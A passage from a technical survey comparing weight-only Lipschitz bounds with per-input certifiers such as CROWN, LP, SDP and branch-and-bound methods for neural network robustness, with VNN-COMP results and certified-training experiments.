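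CROWN also certified larger radii than a slower method, the linear program of Weng and colleagues. On the three-layer MNIST network, the linear program certified 0.0243 in ℓ∞ and 0.497 in ℓ2, while CROWN certified 0.0258 and 0.508. The linear program took 53 seconds per image in ℓ∞ and almost 12 minutes in ℓ2, while CROWN took between 1 and 1.5 seconds. The linear program used pre-activation bounds from Fast-Lin, and their looseness outweighed the advantage of the triangle relaxation. With two layers, where those bounds are exact, the linear program certified larger radii than CROWN, by 1% in ℓ∞ and 10% in ℓ2.

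Zhang and colleagues also tested CROWN on six-layer CIFAR-10 networks with tanh or arctangent activations. The average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.025, about half the radius for the ReLU network of the same size, and the computation took almost a fifth longer. The networks were trained separately, so the smaller radius may reflect differences between them as much as the relaxation.

### Comparisons of Lipschitz constants

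Other papers compare the Lipschitz constants instead of the certified radii. Halving the constant doubles the radius, but if the constant is local, the radius cannot extend past the ball where the constant holds.

On Shi and colleagues' three-layer MNIST network, the ℓ∞ product bound was 4.7 times their local bound. On Weng and colleagues' three-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lip's ℓ∞ radius was about 180 times the product bound's, although Fast-Lip is the looser of the two gradient methods. Since the depth and dataset are the same, the gap must depend strongly on other things, such as width and the size of the weights. Shi and colleagues write that products of layer norms typically give vacuous bounds. That is fair for the row-sum norms they use, but too harsh for spectral norms on shallow networks.

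Kuang and colleagues cite much larger factors from the RecurJac paper (10²) and the LipSDP paper (above 10²⁰), but they do not state what the product bound was measured against in either case, so neither factor can be converted into a ratio of certified radii. LipSDP is a weight-only method, so a large gap between it and the product bound would not be evidence in favour of per-input certifiers.

The 2018 tables compare the best per-input certifiers of the time with the weakest weight-only bound. They do not include LipSDP or ECLipsE, which came later. If rescaling reduced the product bound of the four-layer MNIST network by a factor of 1.22, as it did on the much narrower network of Kuang and colleagues, the bound's radius would rise from 0.177 to 0.216, above Fast-Lin's 0.189. If ECLipsE reduced the product bound by 1.5, its factor on that narrower network, the radius would rise to 0.266,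 above CROWN's 0.228. On the seven-layer network, where the gap is a factor of 260, neither would make a visible difference.

### One computation per network or one per input

Weng and colleagues call the product bound's time per image negligible. The table gives the measured ℓ2 times for Fast-Lin and CROWN on a single processor thread. It also gives CROWN's estimated total time for the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with one rival class per image.

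| Network | Fast-Lin, per image | CROWN, per image | CROWN, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.14 s | 0.13 s | 22 minutes |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.71 s | 1.26 s | 3.5 hours |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1.78 s | 3.79 s | 10.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 26.0 s | 42.5 s | 4.9 days |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 40.0 s | 71.5 s | 8.3 days |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 12.6 s | 21.8 s | 2.5 days |

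On the seven-layer network, classifying one image takes about 8.4 million multiplications, and the product bound needs no more than that once L is known. CROWN needs roughly 54 billion to bound the hidden layers at a single radius, as many as classifying 6,400 images. The search for the largest radius repeats this work at each step, and Weng and colleagues allowed up to 15 steps. Someone who only needs to check one radius can skip the search and save most of the time. Using several processor cores or a graphics processor reduces the running time but doesn't change the ratio between the two methods' multiplication counts.

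Better weight-only methods take longer than the product bound, but they too run only once per network. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds on a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, less time than CROWN took on one image with a seven-layer network.

Because the weight-only radius takes less computation than CROWN, one can compute it for every image first and run CROWN only on those whose radius falls short of the target. For a target ℓ2 radius of 0.1 on the four-layer MNIST network, where the product bound averages 0.110 even against the runner-up class, a large share of the images might not need CROWN. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, almost every image would still need it unless the target were very small.

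## Why do per-input bounds also fall short, and what tightens them?

Per-input bounds weaken with depth too. In tests by Weng and colleagues in 2018, the best attack succeeded at about 4 times Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radius on a two-layer MNIST network and about 16 times on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Part of this increase could come from weaker attacks, and the two networks also differ in dataset and training. The evidence is clearer for tiny networks, where Reluplex could compute the exact distortion. That distortion was 2.5 times Fast-Lin's radius with two layers and 3.0 times with three.

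### How errors build up from layer to layer

Loose pre-activation bounds in one layer loosen those of the next, and a network that passes a number through unchanged shows how quickly these errors can grow. Let each layer compute

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which always equals x, and feed the result into the next layer, which does the same. Take x0 = 0, so that x ranges over [−ε, ε]. Both neurons are unstable, and Fast-Lin gives both the slope ½. It finds that y lies within ε/2 of x, so its range for y is [−1.5ε, 1.5ε]. The second layer starts from this wider range and ends with [−2.25ε, 2.25ε]. Each layer multiplies the width by 1.5, so after ten layers the range is 58 times too wide.

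Suppose a neuron after the second layer receives y + 2ε. This input's true range is [ε, 3ε], so the neuron is always on. Fast-Lin's lower bound on the input is −0.25ε, so it treats the neuron as unstable and adds a relaxation gap that a tighter bound would avoid.

The product bound does worse on this network, since it doubles with every layer. CROWN's rule picks a slope of 1 here and also doubles the range. A slope of 0 gives the exact range, and so does the linear program with the triangle relaxation. Slightly different weights defeat the linear program as well. If each layer computes 3·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(−x) − 2x, the output still equals x, but the program can choose x = 0 and set the first ReLU to ε/2 and the second to 0. Its range also grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer. (A neuron with a large enough bias is always on and can carry x itself through the layer.)

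A smaller ball would not help at x0 = 0, because the ranges shrink in proportion to ε and the neurons stay unstable. At an input further from zero, all the neurons are stable in a small ball and the bounds are exact.

Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to certify. A tool called ReluSplitter makes hard test problems by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. For instance, it can replace a neuron whose value z always lies between 1 and 3 with ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.

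### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Salman and colleagues used their 22 CPU-years to measure how much of the gap comes from a poor choice of lines. They solved the triangle relaxation's linear programs for every neuron, which gives the tightest bound possible for any method that relaxes each ReLU separately.

The table gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the share of test images that the network misclassified, either unperturbed or after an attack. The other columns give the share that each method could not certify. The exact solver did not always finish within its limit of one hour per image.

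| Training | ε in ℓ∞ | Attack | Exact solver | Linear program | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.05 | 6.1% | 11.4% | 23.3% | 33.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

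In the first row, the linear program certifies 8.7% of the images that Wong and Kolter's bound misses. The exact solver proved that at least another 12.9% are robust, but the linear program cannot certify them. The gap is small only for the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound.

Salman and colleagues also compared radii on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's distortion was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, even for the linear program. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times the radius. Ten images is a small sample, but the robust-error results support the same conclusion. Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier and give three causes. The method bounds each neuron's range separately, errors carry over from layer to layer, and every unstable neuron adds some looseness.

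### What relaxations can express in principle

A network might be hard to certify only because training produced unsuitable weights. Several theorems address whether another network computing the same function would be easier to certify.

In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it with bounds from interval bound propagation as close as desired to the true range. In 2021, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network classifying just three points, interval bound propagation cannot prove some valid specification about those points. The two results are compatible because the first allows a small error.

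Baader and colleagues extended this work to tighter relaxations in 2024. They call a network precisely analysable if a relaxation finds its exact output range on every input box. Tighter relaxations let precisely analysable networks represent more functions of one input. With several inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on simple functions such as max(x1, x2). If the maximum is written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. They prove that every ReLU network that computes the maximum has this kind of error on some box.

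A certificate requires only a positive lower bound on the margin, so a relaxation can certify a network without analysing it precisely. The theorem therefore does not rule out accurate networks that single-neuron relaxations can certify.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev later studied relaxations that treat several neurons together. These remain incomplete even when they optimally capture any fixed number of neurons and layers. They become complete if a polynomial number of suitable neurons is added to the network, or if the input region is divided into convex pieces. Adding neurons does not make single-neuron relaxations complete, and they can need more pieces than multi-neuron relaxations do.

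### Relaxing a ReLU together with its inputs

The next few methods are easiest to compare on the margin

g(x) = 2.5 − a − b, where a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum a + b never exceeds 2, so the true minimum of g is 0.5. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so the triangle relaxation allows a = b = 1.5 at the input (1, 0). Its lower bound on the margin is −0.5, and it certifies nothing.

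Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020) relax a ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs instead of the single number z. The triangle's upper line for a is ½(x1 + x2 + 2). Over the input square, two tighter limits hold:

a ≤ x1 + 1 and a ≤ x2 + 1.

The triangle's line is the average of these two. Similarly, b is at most x1 + 1 and at most 1 − x2. Adding a ≤ x2 + 1 to b ≤ 1 − x2 gives a + b ≤ 2, so the bound on the margin is exactly 0.5.

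A neuron with d inputs can have on the order of 2^d such inequalities. Listing them all is impossible for wide layers, but a fast procedure finds the one that a proposed solution violates most. The certifier can therefore solve the linear program, add the violated inequalities and solve it again.

The inequalities assume that the neuron's inputs fill a box. This holds in the first layer for ℓ∞ perturbations, but in later layers the inputs are outputs of other neurons, and many combinations in the box never occur.

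### Relaxing several neurons together

PRIMA (Müller et al., 2022) instead uses constraints that link several neurons in the same layer. It chooses a small group of unstable neurons and bounds each pre-activation, as well as sums and differences of them. It then computes inequalities that hold for the group's outputs under every on/off pattern. These inequalities go into a linear program together with the triangles.

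For the margin g, grouping the two neurons gives a + b ≤ 2 directly. PRIMA can also help where relaxing a neuron together with its inputs does not. In the three-neuron function of Geuchen and colleagues, at the input (2, 1) with a Euclidean radius of 1, the true minimum is 1, but the triangle relaxation proves a lower bound of only 0.646. Relaxing each ReLU over the surrounding box does not improve this bound. But the first two pre-activations always sum to zero, so the difference between their ReLUs is exactly x1 − x2. Adding this equation raises the bound to 1.

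A group of k neurons can have 2^k on/off patterns, so PRIMA uses small groups and approximates their constraints. It can still miss dependencies among many neurons.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) start from an exact description of the ReLU. The output a equals ReLU(z) exactly when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a·(a − z) = 0.

The equation contains products of unknowns, so a linear program cannot handle it. The semidefinite relaxation treats each product, such as a·z, as a separate unknown and collects these unknowns in a matrix. It requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, a condition that any matrix built from actual products satisfies. This links all the neurons, including those in the same layer.

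On the example, the semidefinite relaxation gives a lower bound of 1.5 − √2, or about 0.086. This is below the true minimum of 0.5 but still positive, so the semidefinite relaxation certifies the ball, while the triangle relaxation does not.

The remaining error comes from a solution that averages two impossible cases. In the first, the input is (1, 1) with a = 1.71 and b = 0.71, although the real outputs there are 2 and 0. In the second, the input is (1, −1) and the values of a and b are swapped. The product a·(a − z) should be 0 for each neuron, but it is −0.5 for one and 0.5 for the other in the first case, and the reverse in the second. The relaxation allows this solution because it only requires each neuron's product to be 0 on average.

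A doubly non-negative relaxation also requires products of non-negative quantities to be non-negative. For an actual ReLU, a − z is never negative, so the product of the two neurons' differences cannot be negative. In the averaged solution above, that product is −0.21, so the extra condition excludes that solution.

In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested a faster way to solve this relaxation. Standard solvers work with the whole matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the time for each step grows with the cube. Their method writes the matrix as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, so the number of unknowns grows only linearly.

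This makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum above the global one, and that value would not be a valid lower bound on the margin. The method therefore looks for multipliers that prove the solution is a global minimum. It has to search because the extra non-negativity conditions allow many sets of multipliers, only some of which may give a proof.

On random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, the method matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases. Across wider and deeper variants, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the faster solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the configuration. But the deeper networks had only four neurons per hidden layer, and none of the networks was trained. The search for multipliers still uses a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so only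 the uncertified part of the method scales well so far.

Two other papers look for cases where semidefinite ideas take less computation. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies one-layer networks in which each neuron shares inputs with at most one other neuron. The problem then splits into parts with one or two neurons, and a fairly small relaxation suffices, but a fully connected layer does not meet this condition. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies a semidefinite relaxation to one layer at a time. It bounds a weighted sum of ReLUs whose pre-activations lie in the intersection of a box, an ellipsoid and the image of an input ellipsoid under the layer's weights. It replaces the semidefinite condition with a simpler one based on diagonal dominance. Like SDP-CROWN, it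 can use Euclidean information that separate ranges do not capture.

### Cutting planes without a linear-programming solver

A cutting plane is an inequality, such as a + b ≤ 2, that holds for every real input but rules out false solutions such as a = b = 1.5. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, adds cutting planes to the CROWN family's bound propagation.

Since a + b − 2 is never positive, adding any non-negative multiple of it to the margin cannot raise the result. The certifier can therefore bound

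2.5 − a − b + μ·(a + b − 2)

for any μ ≥ 0. With μ = 0 the bound is −0.5. With μ = 1 the terms in a and b cancel, which leaves 0.5. GCP-CROWN adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes, so every intermediate value gives a valid bound. It takes the cutting planes themselves from a mixed-integer solver, a program for problems with both continuous and yes/no variables.

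BICCOS, a later method, obtains cutting planes from cases the verifier has already proved safe. For example, if the verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists with neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, then any adversarial example must satisfy s3 ≤ s7, where s3 and s7 are 1 for on and 0 for off. The verifier can use this inequality in other cases.

### Branch and bound

All these relaxations generally leave some error. Branch and bound can remove it by splitting unstable neurons into an "on" case and an "off" case, each of which is easier to bound. If the lower bound on the margin is positive in a case, that case is verified. Otherwise the verifier splits another neuron and repeats the check. It can also run an attack to look for a real adversarial example.

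One split is enough for the single-input function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(x + 2) + 1.25.

Recall that f is never below 0.25 but that the linear program certifies only a radius of 3 around x0 = 0. With ε = 4, the program's lower bound is −0.25. Now split the second neuron:

- If it is on, f(x) equals ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.25. Replacing ReLU(x) by x/2 gives the bound 0.25.
- If it is off, f(x) equals ReLU(x) + 1.25, which is at least 1.25.

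Both bounds are positive, so the ball is safe. The same argument works for every larger radius.

In this example the verifier did not need the condition x ≥ −2 that defines the "on" case. It often does need such a condition, but back-substitution cannot use one directly. β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0.

Consider the modified example network, where the bias of y2 is +0.25, with ε = 0.4 around (1, 0). If y2 is on, the margin is 2·x1 + 4·x2 − 0.5, and its minimum over the whole ball is −0.9. That minimum lies at x2 = −0.4, where y2 is actually off. Since y2 = 2·x2 + 0.25 is non-negative in this case, subtracting β·y2 from the margin cannot raise it. The bound becomes 0.7 − 0.25β − 0.4·|4 − 2β|:

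| β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the margin | −0.90 | −0.35 | 0.20 | −0.85 |

Setting β = 2 cancels x2 and gives a bound of 0.2, the true minimum of the margin. The "off" case also gives 0.2, so the verifier certifies the ball. It searches for the best β by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does for its slopes. α-CROWN could certify this small network without splitting, but in larger networks the multipliers let the bound for each case use all the splits made so far.

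Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, each case contains only linear functions, and the best multipliers make its bound exact. Branch and bound is therefore complete, given enough time. Its running time depends on how early the relaxation can settle each case. A tighter relaxation needs fewer cases but takes longer on each one.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, reduce the work by also shrinking the region that the verifier still has to check. Take the original example network with ε = 0.3, where Fast-Lin's lower bound is −0.096. The linear function behind this bound is

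2·x1 + 1.167·x2 − 1.146.

An adversarial example can exist only where this function is not positive. Within the ball, this requires x1 to be between 0.7 and 0.748 and x2 to be between −0.3 and about −0.218. In this corner y2 is always off, so the margin is 2·x1 − 1, which is at least 0.4. Fast-Lin's bound could not certify the whole ball, but it rules out most of it, and a second, easier calculation rules out the rest. The developers report that this kind of clipping reduced both the problem size and the running time by over 50% when verifying the stability of neural network controllers.

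### Results from the verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on the same problems and cloud computers of equal cost. A verifier receives 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The main-track results, which cover 16 sets of problems, come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The best verifier on each set scores 100, so the maximum is 1,600. The last column comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

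| Verifier | Score, 2025 | Properties reported as proved | Counterexamples | Wrong or missing counterexample | Place, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 11 |
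| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 12 |

SobolBox's 1,122 reported proofs are not certificates, because it relies on sampling and its developer describes its "safe" answers as high-confidence but unsound. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026. Vibecheck, which did not compete in 2025, came second.

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. It combines CROWN's back-substitution with optimised slopes, split constraints, cutting planes and branch and bound. On smaller networks it can also call a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT learns from failed combinations of neuron states, in the same way as solvers for logical formulas. PyRAT and CORA start from zonotopes and split inputs or neurons. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

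The networks are also much larger than those of 2018. One set of problems uses residual networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with 17 or 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Verifiers have 100 seconds per image. The set excludes images that plain CROWN could already certify, so the rest require a tighter method. However, these networks were trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to certify than ordinary networks of the same size. Teams also tune their verifiers for the competition, so the scores may not predict performance on a new network.

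### When a certificate can be wrong

Certifiers have to allow for rounding errors in their own calculations, as DeepPoly does. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness too, while α,β-CROWN runs in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

Even a perfect proof about the exact network may not apply to the program that actually runs. Consider the margin

g(x) = 1.75 − (ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216)

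at x0 = 1 with ε = 0.5. In exact arithmetic, g(x) equals 1.75 − x and is at least 0.25 throughout the ball. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart. At x = 1.5 the sum therefore rounds up to 16,777,218, and the computed margin is −0.25. The certificate is correct for the formula, but the running network changes its classification. A weight-only certificate has the same weakness. This example uses an extreme bias, but Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors could produce adversarial examples for image classifiers that an exact verifier had certified as robust.

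Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to check. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found counterexamples that violated the specification on one kind of hardware but not on another. They published a second set of scores that also accepted counterexamples falling short of a violation by up to one millionth, and these contradicted more claims of safety. NNV's count of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 0 to 19, CORA's from 2 to 20 and NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17, while α,β-CROWN's stayed at 0.

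A tolerance can also create violations that the original problem does not have. Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers recompute its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the result does not count against a verifier that claimed the property was safe. The recomputed output is rounded, so cases very close to the boundary remain ambiguous.

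Verifiers can also have programming errors, and comparing their results does not reveal these errors when every verifier misses the same adversarial example. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's problem sets, addresses this with networks trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. Every problem in the set has a counterexample, so any verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug. Another set encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, whose answers are known in advance.

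In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues aim for a stricter check that requires verifiers to output a proof of every property they report as holding. A smaller, separate program could then check the proof, so users wouldn't have to trust the verifier. This would catch errors in the search and in the bounds, but rounding in the deployed network would still need separate analysis.

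## Does training change which kind of bound is better?

Researchers trained most of the networks compared so far for accuracy alone. How loose a bound is depends on the weights as well as the method, and many sets of weights fit the same training data about equally well. Training can therefore favour weights for which a chosen bound is tight.

Training networks for certification works with both kinds of bound and changes their ranking. In ℓ2, the best deterministic certificates now come from weight-only bounds. In ℓ∞, per-input certifiers lead at a small radius on CIFAR-10, but a weight-only bound on a network with an unusual architecture does better at a larger radius.

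### Training on worst-case margins

Ordinary training minimises a loss that shrinks as the margins grow. If the margins against the rival classes are m₁, m₂ and so on, the usual cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

Wong and Kolter replace each margin in the training loss with a certified lower bound that holds throughout the ball. For an image with one rival class, an actual margin of 3 and a lower bound of −1, the ordinary loss is 0.05 and the robust loss is 1.31. Gradient descent can reduce the robust loss by making the network less sensitive near the image, or by finding weights for which the relaxation is tighter, for example because fewer neurons are unstable.

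IBP takes much less computation per training step. CROWN-IBP (2020) uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output, and gradually shifts to a pure IBP loss during training. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, measured on unperturbed images, and certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust.

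| Training method | ε = 2/255, clean / certified | ε = 8/255, clean / certified | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 68.3% / 53.9% | 28.7% / 21.8% | 659 s |
| IBP, 2018 | 61.5% / 44.8% | 51.0% / 29.2% | 19 s |
| IBP, 2021 | 66.8% / 52.9% | 48.9% / 35.0% | 70 s |
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 71.5% / 54.0% | 46.0% / 33.1% | 87 s |

The two IBP rows use the same bound, but the later version has a better initialisation and a shorter warm-up. These changes alone raised certified accuracy by 8 percentage points at the smaller radius. At the larger radius, both versions beat Wong and Kolter's bound, even though IBP is usually far looser on an ordinary network.

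### Why looser bounds often train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on a convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.3. They first scored each relaxation's tightness by how many images it certified across a range of radii on an ordinarily trained network. Then they trained a new network with each relaxation and certified that network with the same relaxation.

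| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

At least for hBox, training gives worse results than with IBP because the search misses better weights, not because networks suited to the tighter relaxation are less robust. hBox uses ranges for unstable neurons but keeps exact linear expressions for stable ones, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. If training always found the best weights, training with hBox would do at least as well as training with IBP, because it could use the same weights.

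Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a trainable bias w. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1, but the lower bounds behave quite differently:

| w | IBP | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
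| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

CROWN's bound falls from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, because its rule switches the slope of the lower line from 0 to 1. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. hBox's bound also jumps, but when a neuron becomes stable. The IBP and Fast-Lin bounds are always continuous.

The second reason, which they call sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bound changes piecewise linearly. The bounds of Fast-Lin and CROWN contain the fraction u/(u − l) at every unstable neuron, and these fractions multiply and add up through the layers. With three weight layers of 100 neurons, the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But 60,000 is only an upper limit on the degree, so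 it does not prove that the actual loss is this irregular.

A controlled experiment supports the first reason. Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's ranges by a constant ω before every ReLU. In a second version, the widening varied between zero and ω and jumped as the weights changed, which made the bounds tighter but discontinuous. With ω = 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images, averaged over four runs. The discontinuous version certified 81.8% when jumps were rare and 57.0% when they were 1,000 times as frequent. With ω = 2, the figures were 73.4%, 78.3% and 11.3%, the last being about what a network would score by always guessing the same digit. The tighter bounds therefore improved training when jumps were rare, but frequent jumps more than cancelled the benefit.

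Discontinuity and sensitivity do not fully predict the ranking. CROWN-IBP without the shift to IBP has both flaws, while Fast-Lin is only sensitive. Yet CROWN-IBP did better than Fast-Lin in all six combinations of dataset and network that Jovanović and colleagues tested, and in one it beat IBP, by 41.1% to 40.4%. The number of jumps and the shape of the loss must also matter, and yes-or-no labels don't capture them. Jovanović and colleagues also modified the relaxations to remove one flaw at a time, but this often introduced another, and no modified version beat IBP.

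If tight relaxations are hard to train with because of the optimisation, a better optimiser should make them useful. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) takes this approach by smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise to even out jumps and small local optima. The full CROWN-IBP method, which finishes training with IBP, already outperforms IBP alone in many cases.

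### Mixing adversarial examples into the loss

IBP's robust loss, by contrast, is easy to optimise, but it overestimates the worst-case loss so much that training suppresses useful features along with harmful ones. Later methods reduce this effect by training with bounds that are not guaranteed to hold.

SABR searches for an adversarial example inside the ball and runs IBP only on a small box around it. The box covers a part of the ball where the network is weak, and the resulting intervals are much narrower than those for the full ball. MTL-IBP instead uses an adjustable weighted sum of two losses, one computed at an adversarial example and the other from IBP on the full ball. TAPS and STAPS combine interval bounds and adversarial search within a single network.

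These training losses can be too low because they may miss a worse perturbation. This does not affect the final certificate, because after training a sound verifier with a tighter relaxation and branch and bound checks the full ball around each test image. Training only has to produce a network that this verifier can certify.

### Penalising the Lipschitz bound

A weight-only bound can enter the loss in the same way. Lipschitz-margin training, from 2018, adds √2·εL to the score of every incorrect class. The correct class must still score highest after this addition, which training can achieve by increasing the margin or reducing L.

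GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an extra class for "not certified". The extra class's score is the highest that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class. For example, if the predicted class scores 4, its only rival scores 1, and the margin between them has a Lipschitz bound of 10, then for ε = 0.2 the extra class scores 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. The predicted class scores higher, so the input is certified. Training treats the extra class as a wrong answer.

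Under this kind of training, the product bound can become nearly tight. Kuang and colleagues cite such a result from Leino and colleagues and suggest that it arises because a large network has many sets of weights that compute nearly the same function, so training can often lower the product of the norms without changing the predictions much. Their proof covers only networks without ReLUs whose square weight matrices multiply to the identity, for which minimising the product of the norms makes the bound exact.

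Power iteration underestimates norms when it stops early, and training can also exploit this error. When Huang and colleagues used only two steps from a random starting vector for each batch, their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 76.7% but a certified accuracy of only 0.5%. With ten steps, certified accuracy rose to 51.6%. Reusing the vectors from earlier in training gave 54.3% with two steps.

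### Kuang and colleagues' training experiments

Kuang and colleagues tested whether the product bound is good enough for training when the architecture suits it. They trained small MNIST networks with hidden layers of 100 neurons under ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. Their loss was the cross-entropy plus μ times the product bound. Every 200 steps, they raised μ if the bound was above the limit and lowered it otherwise.

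They also replaced each ReLU with two outputs, the cosine and sine of the neuron's value. When the value changes, this pair moves the same distance around a circle, so none of the change is lost as it would be in a ReLU that is off.

At seven of the ten limits, this network reached a lower training loss than each of four kinds of Lipschitz-limited ReLU layers based on the semidefinite approach. One of the four, the convex potential layer, did better at the three tightest limits. When Kuang and colleagues kept ordinary ReLUs and only penalised the product bound, the loss at the limit of 10 was 11 times that of the best method. But at the three loosest limits, this version slightly beat Sandwich, a layer that uses the full set of weights allowed by LipSDP.

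A large drop in training loss can correspond to a much smaller increase in margin. At the limit of 100, the cosine–sine network's loss was 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's. If all nine rival classes score equally, the margin on a typical training image is about 20.8 for the cosine–sine network and 19.9 for Sandwich, which gives certified ℓ2 radii of 0.147 and 0.141. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 reduced the cosine–sine network's loss by a factor of 65,000. By the same rough calculation, however, its margin only doubled while the constant grew tenfold, so the certified radius shrank from 0.69 to 0.147.

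Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, and Kuang and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy. The experiments show that the product bound can compete with semidefinite methods as a training constraint on small MNIST networks, but they don't show this for larger images. Most of the gain over ordinary ReLU networks comes from the new activation.

### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

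One can also build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, instead of penalising the norms. The product bound is then 1, however the weights change during training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks.

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm would satisfy the condition, but it would usually shrink the margin too, as it does in random networks. The more successful designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. They stretch no direction more than another, so it no longer matters whether the worst directions of neighbouring layers line up. One example is a block reflector, which reverses the part of a vector in a chosen subspace and leaves the rest unchanged.

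ReLU still makes the product bound loose. To compute |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a ReLU network can use ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, and no choice of weights brings it down to 1. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use MaxMin, which sorts each pair of neuron values and so preserves the vector's length. If the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, which the last layer can combine into |x| with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2. Both matrices then have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is also 1, which is exact.

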